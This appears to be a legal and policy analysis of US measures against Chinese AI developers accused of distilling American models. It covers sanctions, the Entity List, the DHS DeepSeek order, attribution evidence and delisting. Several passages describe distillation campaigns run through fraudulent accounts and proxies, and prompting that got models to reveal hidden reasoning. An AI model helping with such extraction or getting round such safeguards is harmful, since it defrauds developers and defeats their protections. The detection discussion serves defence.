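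Naming a parent company has larger consequences than naming a seed investor, because blocking the parent would also block every business it owns at least half of. The State Department could avoid this by choosing five of the milder measures, and it could leave the parent's foreign executives unnamed, as it did with MiraclePlus's in October.

### What an investor can be expected to check

Governments have reason to pursue funders because a stolen design or model is worth little to a thief who can't pay for chips and staff. An engineer like Ding can serve a short sentence and find another backer. Investors have more to lose and can more easily turn down a risky deal, so threatening them with sanctions may prevent thefts that prison does not. Sanctions also reach backers whom the victim would struggle to sue, and Steptoe suggests that American companies may want to press the government to impose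 them.

If the State Department's account is right, MiraclePlus had good reason to ask questions about Ding's company. An online advertisement for the company, quoted in Ding's indictment, cited experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". An investor could easily have asked where the designs came from and whether Google, where Ding still worked, knew about the venture. Designating an investor on those facts need not deter investors who ask such questions.

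PAIPA does not protect that investor, however. It lists no checks that would count as a defence, and the support clause would apply equally to a fund that asked about theft, was told a convincing lie and invested. Founders routinely sell their experience at a famous company, which is lawful and is much of what early investors pay for. A fund that buys dozens of small stakes a year can't search every founder's computer for stolen files. Funds would probably avoid founders who have left American AI companies, which would make it harder for many honest engineers to raise money.

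The problem would be worse if the State Department applied the same theory to distillation. An investor may well recognise a pitch built on a former employer's files, but would find it much harder to tell whether a developer trained on another model's answers with permission, in breach of a contract, or through false accounts. Lawyers still disagree about which of these is theft. Funds that depend on dollars would probably leave first. Chinese state funds and domestic banks would have less reason to leave, so the developer might lose its foreign shareholders but keep its domestic funding.

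Lobbying for designations adds to the risk, since a developer could ask officials to act against the backers of a cheaper rival. The department could answer much of the objection without a new law by naming only funders who knew of the theft or ignored clear signs of it, and by saying publicly which signs it relied on. It could also tell investors that selling their stake and handing over records would count in favour of removal. MiraclePlus's talks will give some indication of whether the department is willing to do that.

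## What a listing would mean for users of the copied model

Sanctions on a developer would also affect the people who use its models, many of whom work for American companies. Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, and the delivery company DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Moonshot's Kimi, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. In October 2026 the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, were all Chinese. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported in July that Qwen had passed a billion downloads.

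A user can pay the developer for access to a model on its servers, download weights it has published for free, host those weights for other people, or send the developer something such as a software fix or training data. The legal risk of each depends on whether OFAC has blocked the developer or BIS has put it on the Entity List. OFAC has not yet blocked any of the accused developers, so some of these risks have to be judged from cases about other software.

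### Paying a blocked developer

If OFAC blocked Moonshot, Americans could no longer pay it for anything, including the use of Kimi on Moonshot's own servers, whether they paid directly or through an American reseller that passed on part of each fee. Free trials would be forbidden too, because blocking generally also bars Americans from receiving the company's services.

Civil liability is strict, so an American company can break the law without knowing that Moonshot gets a share of its subscription. The maximum fine for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. Congress set that sum at $250,000, and inflation adjustments have raised it above $375,000. A start-up that bought $40 of credits could face the same maximum as one that spent $100,000, though in practice OFAC considers what the company knew, how careful it was and whether it reported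 itself. Since 2024 OFAC has had ten years to bring a case. Only people who break the rules wilfully risk prison.

OFAC often gives customers time to end their dealings with a sanctioned company, as it did in the MiraclePlus case, and a company with a paid Kimi service built into its product could reasonably hope for something similar.

### Whether free weights are "informational materials"

Downloading published weights involves no payment, but the ban on receiving goods or services from a blocked company could still cover it. The user's best defence is an exemption in IEEPA, which bars the president from using the Act to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "any information or informational materials", whether the trade is commercial or not. This exemption is why Americans may import books and films from Iran. It should also apply under PAIPA, which relies on IEEPA's power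 to freeze property.

CustomsMobile's *§ 582.305 Information or informational materials* gives OFAC's standard definition, which includes publications, tapes, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. The list is not exhaustive, and the exemption for informational materials applies whatever the format. A file that anyone in the world may download and copy is much like a publication. In 2020 two federal judges halted restrictions on TikTok partly because of this exemption.

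TikTok's videos, however, are plainly a form of expression. Weights are numbers that only a computer can use, and people download them to run the model. A separate Justice Department rule under IEEPA, which restricts transfers of Americans' bulk sensitive data to countries such as China, defines "information or informational materials" narrowly. In that rule, eCFR's *§ 202.226 Information or informational materials* limits the term to "expressive material". The definition does not bind OFAC, but OFAC could adopt the same reading, and a court would then have to decide whether a model's weights are expressive.

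OFAC has also long limited the exemption to works that already exist at the time of the transaction. Published weights meet this test, but answers from a model on the developer's servers do not, because the model writes them only when the customer asks. The exemption would therefore not cover a customer who pays for those answers, or an American company that commissioned a custom model.

Even if weights are not informational materials, OFAC would have to explain how a user who runs a downloaded copy is dealing in the developer's property. Developers usually publish weights under a licence. Zhipu, for example, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work without paying. OFAC counts copyrights as property, so it could argue that the user continues to rely on a blocked company's copyright. The user could reply that copyright doesn't cover the weights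 because a training program produced them, not a human author. No American court has settled that question.

### The Tornado Cash case

The closest precedent on free software is Tornado Cash, which OFAC blocked in August 2022. It is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pool many users' cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders cannot easily see who paid whom. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The programs, called smart contracts, run automatically when someone sends them funds. In 2020 the developers had permanently given up the power to change or remove at least twenty of them.

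Six Tornado Cash users sued. One had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. On November 26, 2024, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in their favour.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) wrote for the court that IEEPA lets the president block only property, which must be capable of being owned. An owner can keep others out, but nobody could stop anyone from using the unchangeable programs in this case. Even the sanctions did not stop North Koreans from withdrawing their money. The Treasury argued that the programs were contracts or services, both of which its regulations count as property. The court answered that a contract needs two parties, and that software is a tool for providing a service, not the service itself.

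The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. Its explanation, quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, cited "novel legal and policy issues" and did not concede that the sanctions had been unlawful. The Treasury then argued that the case was moot, but the users still wanted a judgment, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, and the district court gave them one that April. One of the developers, Roman Semenov, stayed on the list, as DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* noted. OFAC can therefore still block the people behind a program even when it cannot block the program.

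The ruling gives users of open weights only limited help. A developer cannot recall published weights, just as Tornado Cash's developers could not switch off their programs. But Willett distinguished those programs from patents and copyrights, which somebody owns, and from software that its operator can still change. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* predicts that the reasoning will not apply where an organisation keeps some control over its network. An AI developer may claim copyright in its weights, and it controls its paid service. The decision also binds courts in only three states.

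OFAC's own conduct in the Tornado Cash case may help users more. Five weeks after it blocked the mixer, OFAC said people could still interact with the open-source code as long as they did not use the mixer. OFAC therefore accepted the copying of code even while it claimed more power than the court later allowed.

Downloading and running free weights would probably be lawful, although a cautious company would want OFAC to confirm this. OFAC could argue that running a model is more like using Tornado Cash than reading its code, but the comparison seems weak. Everyone who used the mixer added money to a pool that helped hide other people's transfers, including the hackers'. A company that runs Kimi on its own computers sends nothing to Moonshot and does nothing for Moonshot's other users.

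### Hosting the weights, and sending something back

An American cloud company that downloads free weights and charges customers to use them is in much the same legal position as the user, but it has more money at stake. If the licence required it to share revenue with the blocked developer, continuing to pay would be illegal.

If a listed developer publishes its models on a site such as Hugging Face, the site gives it an account, stores its files and distributes its new releases, all of which looks like a service to a blocked company. The site could argue that it only carries informational materials, but it might well close the account first. It would be harder to object to copies that other people had uploaded.

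In the summer of 2026 the administration considered sanctions and a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The administration shelved the ideas after an outcry from the technology industry. Even the cloud ban, as reported, might not have applied to a company that ran free model weights without dealing with their developer.

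Contributing code or data to a blocked developer is riskier than downloading its model, because sanctions orders generally forbid Americans to provide it with goods or services, paid or unpaid. A programmer who submits a bug fix to Moonshot has done free work for the company. Publishing the same fix publicly on a personal page would be much easier to defend as sharing information. Private training data is a clearer case, because the exemption, as defined in *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306*, does not cover exports of controlled items that are not publicly available, and preparing data for a blocked company would be a service to it anyway.

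### Why the Entity List barely affects users

An Entity List entry restricts only what others supply to the developer, so Americans could keep paying Moonshot and downloading its weights. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the export rules impose no obligations on people when neither their items nor their activities are covered.

Zhipu, for example, is already on the list. It released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, and evaluators at NIST, which like BIS is part of the Commerce Department, judged it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release, according to National Law Review. Commerce had cut Zhipu off from American technology but had not discouraged anyone from using its models.

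The export rules also exempt unclassified software and technology that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Weights that anyone may download and pass on should qualify. The exemption also protects users if a developer trained its model on smuggled chips, as a White House official accused Moonshot of doing, because the ban on using an item that one knows was involved in a violation applies only to items the rules cover.

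The same exemption also lets an American programmer post a correction on a public website, where a listed developer can download it like anyone else. Sending the developer unpublished code or private technical data could require a licence. A user might also supply technology without meaning to, for example by pasting an employer's unpublished design into a chatbot that runs on a listed company's servers.

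Civil liability for export violations is also strict. The maximum fines are close to those for breaking sanctions, and BIS can bar a violator from exporting. National Law Review warns companies with export-control obligations that their interactions with Chinese models can create a risk of violations. Running the weights on a company's own computers avoids this particular risk, because the questions stay on those computers. A listing would give careful companies a reason to drop the developer's paid service and use its free weights instead. The developer would lose revenue, but its model might remain as popular as before.

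Hosts also have to consider whom they are working for. An American cloud company can run a listed developer's free weights for its own customers. But if Moonshot paid a data centre in Malaysia to run Kimi for Moonshot's customers, the November 2026 chip rule could apply. VOA reports that BIS will review requests from existing operators case by case.

### Banning a model from government systems

Governments can also restrict a model's use directly by refusing to buy or run it. The Department of Homeland Security did this to DeepSeek in an order it signed on July 24, 2026, and made public on October 19. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). A private vendor can therefore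 lose federal sales for building on weights it downloaded lawfully and for free.

The order is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which an interagency council reviews possible risks in government technology and recommends exclusions. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that three departments or agencies then decide on those recommendations, each for a different part of the government, with DHS responsible for civilian agencies. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the affected company has 30 days to respond to the council's recommendation and, after an order, 60 days to appeal to a federal court in Washington. Federal contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must watch for new orders.

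DHS's main concern in this order was that DeepSeek's app sends users' questions and personal details to servers in China, where the authorities could obtain them. It did not accuse DeepSeek of copying. The data transfer is a strong reason to ban the app, but it does not apply to weights that an agency runs on its own machines. For those, DHS had to rely on warnings that the models might contain malware or, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content.

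Agencies had 60 days from the signing to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). That period ended in September, before the order became public. DHS will review the order every year. The order does not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems, although Congress had already restricted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies in December 2025, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*. New York, Tennessee and Virginia have their own restrictions on government use.

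The order does not forbid private companies to use DeepSeek for private work, but Steptoe reads it as requiring federal vendors to keep DeepSeek out of their own operations. Steptoe also expects it to discourage technology companies that want government business from using the models for any purpose. If that is right, a purchasing rule could reduce American use of open weights more than an Entity List entry, which does not restrict downloads. But the order covers only one developer. In September the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency linked five other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, to distillation campaigns. That same month Reuters found that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

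Officials have also discussed a milder measure for the private sector. Under a plan that Reuters reported on November 18, companies such as Airbnb would have to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The plan would not ban the models, so its effect would depend on customers objecting to their use.

### Forbidden, allowed and unsettled

The table assumes that the user is American, that the developer is Chinese, and that an Entity List entry covers everything subject to the export rules. The last column applies only to DeepSeek.

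| Act | OFAC blocks the developer | BIS lists the developer | DHS order on civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the developer for access | Forbidden | Allowed, but unpublished technology in a question may need a licence | Forbidden to agencies |
| Downloading and running free weights | Unsettled, probably allowed | Allowed | Forbidden to agencies |
| Hosting free weights for others | Unsettled; forbidden if the developer receives a share | Allowed | Forbidden as a service to agencies |
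| Sending the developer code or data | Forbidden if done for the developer; unsettled if published for everyone | Licence generally needed unless published | Not a separate offence |

OFAC could remove most of the doubt in the second column by publishing guidance or a general licence on the day it blocked a developer. If it waited five weeks, as it did with Tornado Cash, companies using a Chinese model in their products would have to decide whether to switch it off, and would be strictly liable if keeping it on violated the sanctions.

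## The evidence behind a listing, and how a company can contest it

Before OFAC or BIS acts against a developer for copying a model, officials have to link thousands of disguised accounts to a named company. Most of the public evidence for that link comes from American developers that compete with the companies they accuse. How far a company can legally contest its listing depends heavily on which department made it.

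### The accusations of 2026

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, which reports 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and the model's answer.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave counts of exchanges for five of them, which total about 190 million. On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

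| Company | Anthropic's February count | Anthropic's September count | In the agencies' advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | No |
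| MiniMax | 13 million | Named without a count | Yes |
| SenseTime | Not named | Named without a count | No |
| StepFun | Not named | Not named | Yes |

The September counts cover very different periods, so the totals are a poor guide to who was copying fastest. By those counts, DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot about 250,000. DeepSeek's total was about 80 times the count Anthropic reported in February, when Sokhansanj could still suggest that DeepSeek had done little more than AI developers ordinarily do.

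The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba overlap with the almost 29 million that Anthropic reported in its June letter to senators, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates the 29 million to between April 22 and June 5. Not every exchange produced training data. Anthropic reported that Alibaba's staff had also used Claude to help build the company's internal systems, and that Zhipu had used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

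On September 30, OpenAI accused operators of extracting its models' hidden reasoning, which it calls protected reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the activity began in the first week of July, and the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests using one prompting technique, from more than 4,000 users, and it later found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but was unsure whether the rest belonged to the same operation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for naming Moonshot.

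Anthropic described something similar in September, when it wrote that Moonshot and DeepSeek had both found a way to make Claude write out reasoning that Anthropic normally shows only in summary. If that is true, the two companies got the kind of output that best supports a trade-secret claim.

On July 22, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House's Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, to train its own model. In September the three agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

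Anthropic's own report fits this claim poorly. It described Moonshot's campaign as targeting its Opus models, and mentioned an attempt to copy Fable only in its account of Zhipu, which gave up. The dates also fit poorly. Anthropic had shut Fable 5 off for everyone from June 12 until July 1, so any copying for K3 must have happened before the shutdown or in the two weeks before K3's release. Those two weeks would have been very late, though a developer can still use new answers in the last stages of post-training. Officials may have had other evidence. The busiest days of the campaign OpenAI described came after K3's release, so copying on those days could only have helped a later model.

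### From accounts to a company

Investigators usually begin with how an account behaves. Signs of automated collection include round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic also looks for many near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow ability. Such patterns can show that a machine is sending the questions, and sometimes that somebody wants training data, but not who is behind the account. Piyush Sharma, who runs a security company, told CyberScoop that with a volume like Alibaba's "the goal was clearly replication", but a company with thousands of programmers who like Claude would also produce a lot of traffic.

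The next step is to link the accounts. In February Anthropic did this using shared payment methods, coordinated timing, internet addresses and the technical details attached to each request. Such evidence can show that one operator runs a group of accounts, but the operator is often an account seller whose proxy service carries many customers' requests. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so attributing all the requests from those accounts to Alibaba would have blamed it for its competitors' copying.

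Evidence that points to particular people is much better. Anthropic wrote that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Somebody could plant a false name, but it would have to stay consistent with the rest of the traffic. A careful lawyer for the company would instead argue that its engineers had been using Claude on their own initiative, which might explain a handful of accounts but not a system for spreading requests across hundreds of them.

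The text of the requests can reveal even more, because some of the accused companies used Claude to build the systems that copied it. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Such requests are the best available evidence of purpose, since customers seldom tell a supplier how they plan to use its product.

Anthropic also found questions from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers in its traffic. Over ten days, Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 requests to Claude from people who believed they were using Kimi, and showed them Claude's answers. Some of the requests contained confidential material, including surveillance footage and live passwords. Moonshot could reply that a dishonest reseller of Kimi had swapped in Claude without its knowledge. Officials could check this by asking a few of the affected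 customers whether they had dealt with Moonshot directly.

Timing adds a little evidence. The timing of the traffic Anthropic attributed to MiniMax matched the company's published product plans, and nearly half of that traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The switch alone would prove almost nothing, because keen AI users generally move to new models quickly.

The evidence is weaker when the suspected company never opened an account. Anthropic wrote that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It believes MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to harvest conversations, because the service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. The inference is reasonable, but a company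 could also resell Claude in China just to make money.

Other developers' findings can confirm an attribution if they come from separate evidence. In February Anthropic said that industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. OpenAI had told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, which Just Security treats as corroboration. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, pointed out in testimony to the same committee that DeepSeek had itself described using external data to improve its R1 model. Such an admission is stronger evidence than outside inferences, although "external data" can include much more than the answers of American models.

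None of this shows that the Chinese government ordered the copying. The agencies wrote only that it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly warns against reading that phrase to mean that the government directed it. The difference between awareness and direction would matter mainly in a prosecution for economic espionage, as it did in Ding's.

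### How much the copying contributed

An American developer's logs don't record what happens to an answer after it leaves the developer's servers, and the training records that would show this are in China. A copied model sometimes calls itself by the name of the model it was trained on, but a model can also pick up that name from the many chatbot transcripts on the internet, without its developer intending it.

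The agencies claimed that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' strategy. They also criticized DeepSeek's famous figure of $5.6 million for training a model because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. That objection is fair, but it doesn't establish how good DeepSeek's model would have been without the data.

Moonshot's denial credits K3's gains to its architecture, but K3 could owe most of its improvement to that and still have learned from Claude's answers. Some of the best evidence against Moonshot's account comes from people close to the company. The Business Times reported that a person familiar with Moonshot's operations had told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed its development, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. But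 the source is anonymous, and a company that has fallen behind may use American safeguards as an excuse.

No independent test has settled how much K3 or any other accused model gained from another model's answers. A laboratory could train two copies of an open-weight model, one with a few million of Claude's answers and one without, and compare them. Anthropic has done similar research and reports a significant gain from fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. Such an experiment shows how much the answers could improve a model, but an accused company may have used them badly or hardly at all. It also matters who runs the experiment, because the accuser would benefit from a large measured gain and the accused from a small one.

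For most purposes, officials do not need to know how much the copying improved the company's model. Sanctions under PAIPA depend on whether the theft was significant and the threat serious, and placement on the Entity List depends on risk. The size of the gain matters more when officials choose a penalty, because freezing a company's assets is a harsh response to copying that improved its model by a few points on a coding test.

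### From reasonable cause to reasonable doubt

BIS needs only reasonable cause to list a company. OFAC generally applies a similar standard, requiring reason to believe that the target meets the terms of the sanctions order. Neither agency has to warn the company or hear its side first. Both may rely on intelligence reports, news articles, informers or a private company's statement, none of which would normally reach a jury without a witness whom the defence could question.

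In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt to a unanimous jury, or to a judge if the defendant chooses to be tried without a jury. The defendant sees the evidence and can bring its own experts. A civil suit requires less proof than a criminal trial but more than a listing, because the plaintiff has to show only that its account is more likely than not. A listing requires so much less proof than a conviction that Fujian Jinhua could be acquitted and stay on the Entity List.

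If officials had account logs that led to three Moonshot engineers, but no evidence from inside the company, BIS would have more than enough to list the company. OFAC would probably find the logs enough to show who did the copying, but it would still have to show that the copying fits the wording of a sanctions law. A prosecutor would have to name the people responsible, prove what each of them intended, and persuade a jury that the model's answers were a trade secret, all without access to the training records.

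A low standard of evidence is easier to defend for an export listing than for a blocking order. Nobody has a right to buy American technology, and the government may reasonably deny it to a company it merely distrusts. A blocking order takes away the use of property the company already owns, and it lasts until someone decides to lift it. A listing can still ruin a company as thoroughly as a blocking order can.

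### Asking to come off a list

A company that OFAC has blocked can ask for reconsideration at any time. It may argue that OFAC got the facts wrong or that circumstances have changed, and it may offer remedies, such as replacing directors or selling a business. OFAC can question the company, and either side can propose a meeting. OFAC has no deadline for a decision, and cases often take a year or more. MiraclePlus, which denies having invested in Linwei Ding's start-up, can request reconsideration in addition to its talks with officials.

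The End-User Review Committee must vote unanimously to remove a company from the Entity List. The company may not know which facts it has to rebut, because the published entry usually explains the listing in only a sentence or two.

A company listed for distillation would also have trouble showing that it had reformed, whereas an exporter of weapons parts can produce shipping records. The company could close its disguised accounts and promise not to open others, but critics would ask how anyone could verify the promise. It could more usefully let outside auditors inspect the training data for its next model, or watch it delete the answers it had collected from other companies' models. It could not recall a model whose weights it had already published.

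### Xiaomi's victory and Esquel's defeat

Two cases from the early 2020s show how much a challenge to a listing depends on the statute behind the list. In January 2021 the Defense Department put Xiaomi, the phone maker that Anthropic would accuse of distillation five years later, on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies". Congress had ordered the list in 1998, and a November 2020 executive order barred Americans from buying the listed companies' shares. Xiaomi sued. On March 12, 2021, three days before the ban was due to apply to its shares, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the federal district court in Washington suspended it.

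The Defense Department's main evidence was that Xiaomi was investing heavily in 5G and AI and that its founder, Lei Jun, had received a state award for entrepreneurs. Judge Rudolph Contreras observed that both technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics and that hundreds of business leaders had received the award. The statute covered companies "affiliated with" the Chinese military or a ministry, which he read as requiring effective control, and he found no substantial evidence of it. He also doubted the claimed urgency, since the department had left the law unused for nearly twenty years. In May 2021 the department agreed to take Xiaomi off the list.

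In July 2020, BIS put a cotton-spinning mill owned by Esquel, a Hong Kong textile group, on the Entity List over alleged forced labour by members of Muslim minorities. The mill is at Changji, in Xinjiang. Esquel denied the allegation, petitioned the committee and then sued. While the case was pending, the committee agreed to remove the mill if it met certain conditions, but the dispute continued. In July 2022, in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing.

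Xiaomi had sued under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside official decisions that are arbitrary or lack substantial evidence. The Entity List rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts Commerce's decisions from that kind of review. Esquel could therefore argue only that Commerce had plainly exceeded the power Congress gave it. It contended that the list was not meant for human-rights abuses. The judges rejected this argument because the 2018 Act names the protection of human rights among the purposes of export controls, and they did not have to decide whether anyone at the mill had worked under duress.

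A developer that BIS listed for distillation would be in the same legal position as Esquel. Even if it proved that Anthropic had confused it with another customer of the same proxy service, it might still lose in court, because a factual mistake does not mean that BIS exceeded its power. Its only real remedy would be to ask the committee to remove it from the list.

A developer that OFAC blocked would be closer to Xiaomi's position, since the APA does apply to OFAC's decisions. Courts defer heavily to OFAC on facts that touch national security, so a challenge to the account logs would probably fail unless the evidence tying the accounts to the developer was very weak. A legal argument is more promising, because federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision. The developer could concede for the sake of argument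 that it had collected the model's answers, and ask the court to rule that answers anyone can buy cannot be a stolen trade secret. In a PAIPA case, the government might reply that the secretary of state was exercising the president's own power, to which the APA does not apply. Courts have disagreed about how far that exemption extends to officials acting on the president's behalf.

Other companies may not repeat Xiaomi's success, even where review is available. Congress replaced the old military list with the 1260H list, which has a wider definition. In 2025, a judge of the same court upheld the listings of the sensor maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI, for which the department had compiled much fuller records. Alibaba has sought legal redress over its own 1260H listing, saying the claims about it have "no basis in fact or law", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting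 28M Claude Responses*.

### Evidence the company may not see

Sanctions and Entity List decisions rest on unpublished records that often include classified intelligence, as Just Security notes. In a challenge to a blocking order, IEEPA lets the government show the classified part to the judge alone. The company's lawyers then have to argue against evidence they have not read, and the judge has to assess it without their response. Judges have long accepted this for terrorism sanctions, where disclosure could get an informer killed.

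A company with property or a real presence in the United States can demand the unclassified evidence against it. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer such evidence before the president forced the company to sell its American wind farms. A foreign company with nothing in the country usually cannot claim that constitutional protection. Moonshot would thus have a weaker right to an explanation than a Chinese developer with an office in California, even if both faced the same accusation.

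The crucial evidence in a distillation case is likely to be an American developer's account logs, which may not be classified. The developer will want to keep them secret for commercial reasons and because other distillers would learn from them how it detected the distillation. Courts have a tested way of handling such material in ordinary trade-secret suits. The judge lets outside lawyers and experts read it but forbids them to show it to their client. OFAC could offer something similar during reconsideration.

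### A competitor's word

Anthropic and OpenAI would gain customers if Washington blocked the developers of Kimi or Qwen. Anthropic also argues that its findings strengthen the case for export controls on chips, which it already supported. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the agencies' accusations the day after they appeared, saying they lacked factual and legal grounds.

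The companies making these accusations have a stake in the outcome, but they may still be telling the truth, and nobody else has the logs. Anthropic's accounts are specific enough that the accused could disprove parts of them. A false claim that Moonshot had passed its customers' secrets to an American company would also be a serious libel. OpenAI's case against Moonshot is harder to weigh because OpenAI described the campaign in detail but gave little evidence that Moonshot was behind it.

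Officials can look beyond what developers tell them. The agencies evidently drew on more than Anthropic's word, since they named StepFun, which neither of Anthropic's reports mentions, and covered copying from Google's and xAI's models. They also advised developers to secretly alter their models' answers to operators they suspect of distillation. The Next Web objects that each wrong suspicion leaves an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. A listing based on the same mistake would cut a company off from its suppliers or its bank accounts.

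Before naming a company, officials could ask the accuser for the raw logs and have government engineers repeat the attribution without knowing which company the accuser suspects. They could also publish a summary, as Maldonado proposes for the Model Theft Act's list. An accused company could provide evidence too. Moonshot, for example, could try to clear K3 by letting an examiner both sides trust search its training data for text that matches the answers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's logs, without either side seeing the other's files.

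## Retaliation, bargaining and the effect on the targets

A Chinese company that cannot get off an American list can still hope that its government will retaliate. On October 20, 2026, the day after the State Department sanctioned MiraclePlus, Zhisuan and three related entities, China's commerce ministry urged the United States to reverse the decision. The ministry threatened "necessary countermeasures" if Washington did not, Global Times reported. It said Chinese AI companies owed their progress to basic research and sustained investment, not to theft.

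The ministry had given a similar warning on July 27, days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), the ministry called the American position "AI hegemony" and accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American AI companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

### A Chinese counterpart to PAIPA

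On October 26 the ministry published draft rules for punishing foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets. The October designations may have hastened the draft, but its legal basis is older. *貿易戰狼？* (魏, 2025), an article in Taiwan's Liberty Times, reports that China revised its Foreign Trade Law in December 2025, partly to provide more legal countermeasures. A Western trade diplomat quoted in the article said that the government could already stop companies' shipments but had to give a reason, so it was better to have everything in writing.

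The Chinese commerce ministry's draft, translated in full in National Law Review's *China's Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities* (2026), applies if a foreign company, organisation or individual has infringed a Chinese trade secret. The conduct must also endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or pose an "actual threat" to them. Anyone may report a suspected infringement to the ministry, which decides whether to investigate. The accused must answer questions and hand over material, and may present a defence. If they refuse to cooperate, the ministry can decide on the facts it already has.

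The comment period ended on November 24, and the ministry does not seem to have issued final rules by early December. They would take effect the day the ministry issues them. The table compares them with PAIPA.

| Point | PAIPA | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Whose secrets | Those of US persons, a term the Act defines | "Chinese trade secrets", with no definition |
| Conduct | Knowingly taking part in, or benefitting from, a significant theft | Infringement, with no minimum size |
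| Required harm | A significant threat, actual or reasonably likely, to security, foreign policy or the economy | Danger or an "actual threat" to sovereignty, security or development interests |
| Other targets | Supporters, controlled companies, agents, chief executives and directors | None named, though entry bans and loss of permits can affect "relevant personnel" |
| Penalties | At least five of twelve, including blocking, but no ban on importing goods | One or more, including bans on trade and new investment, and fines with no stated limit |
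| Discretion | Sanctions are mandatory once a report names a company, unless the president waives them | The ministry chooses whether to act |
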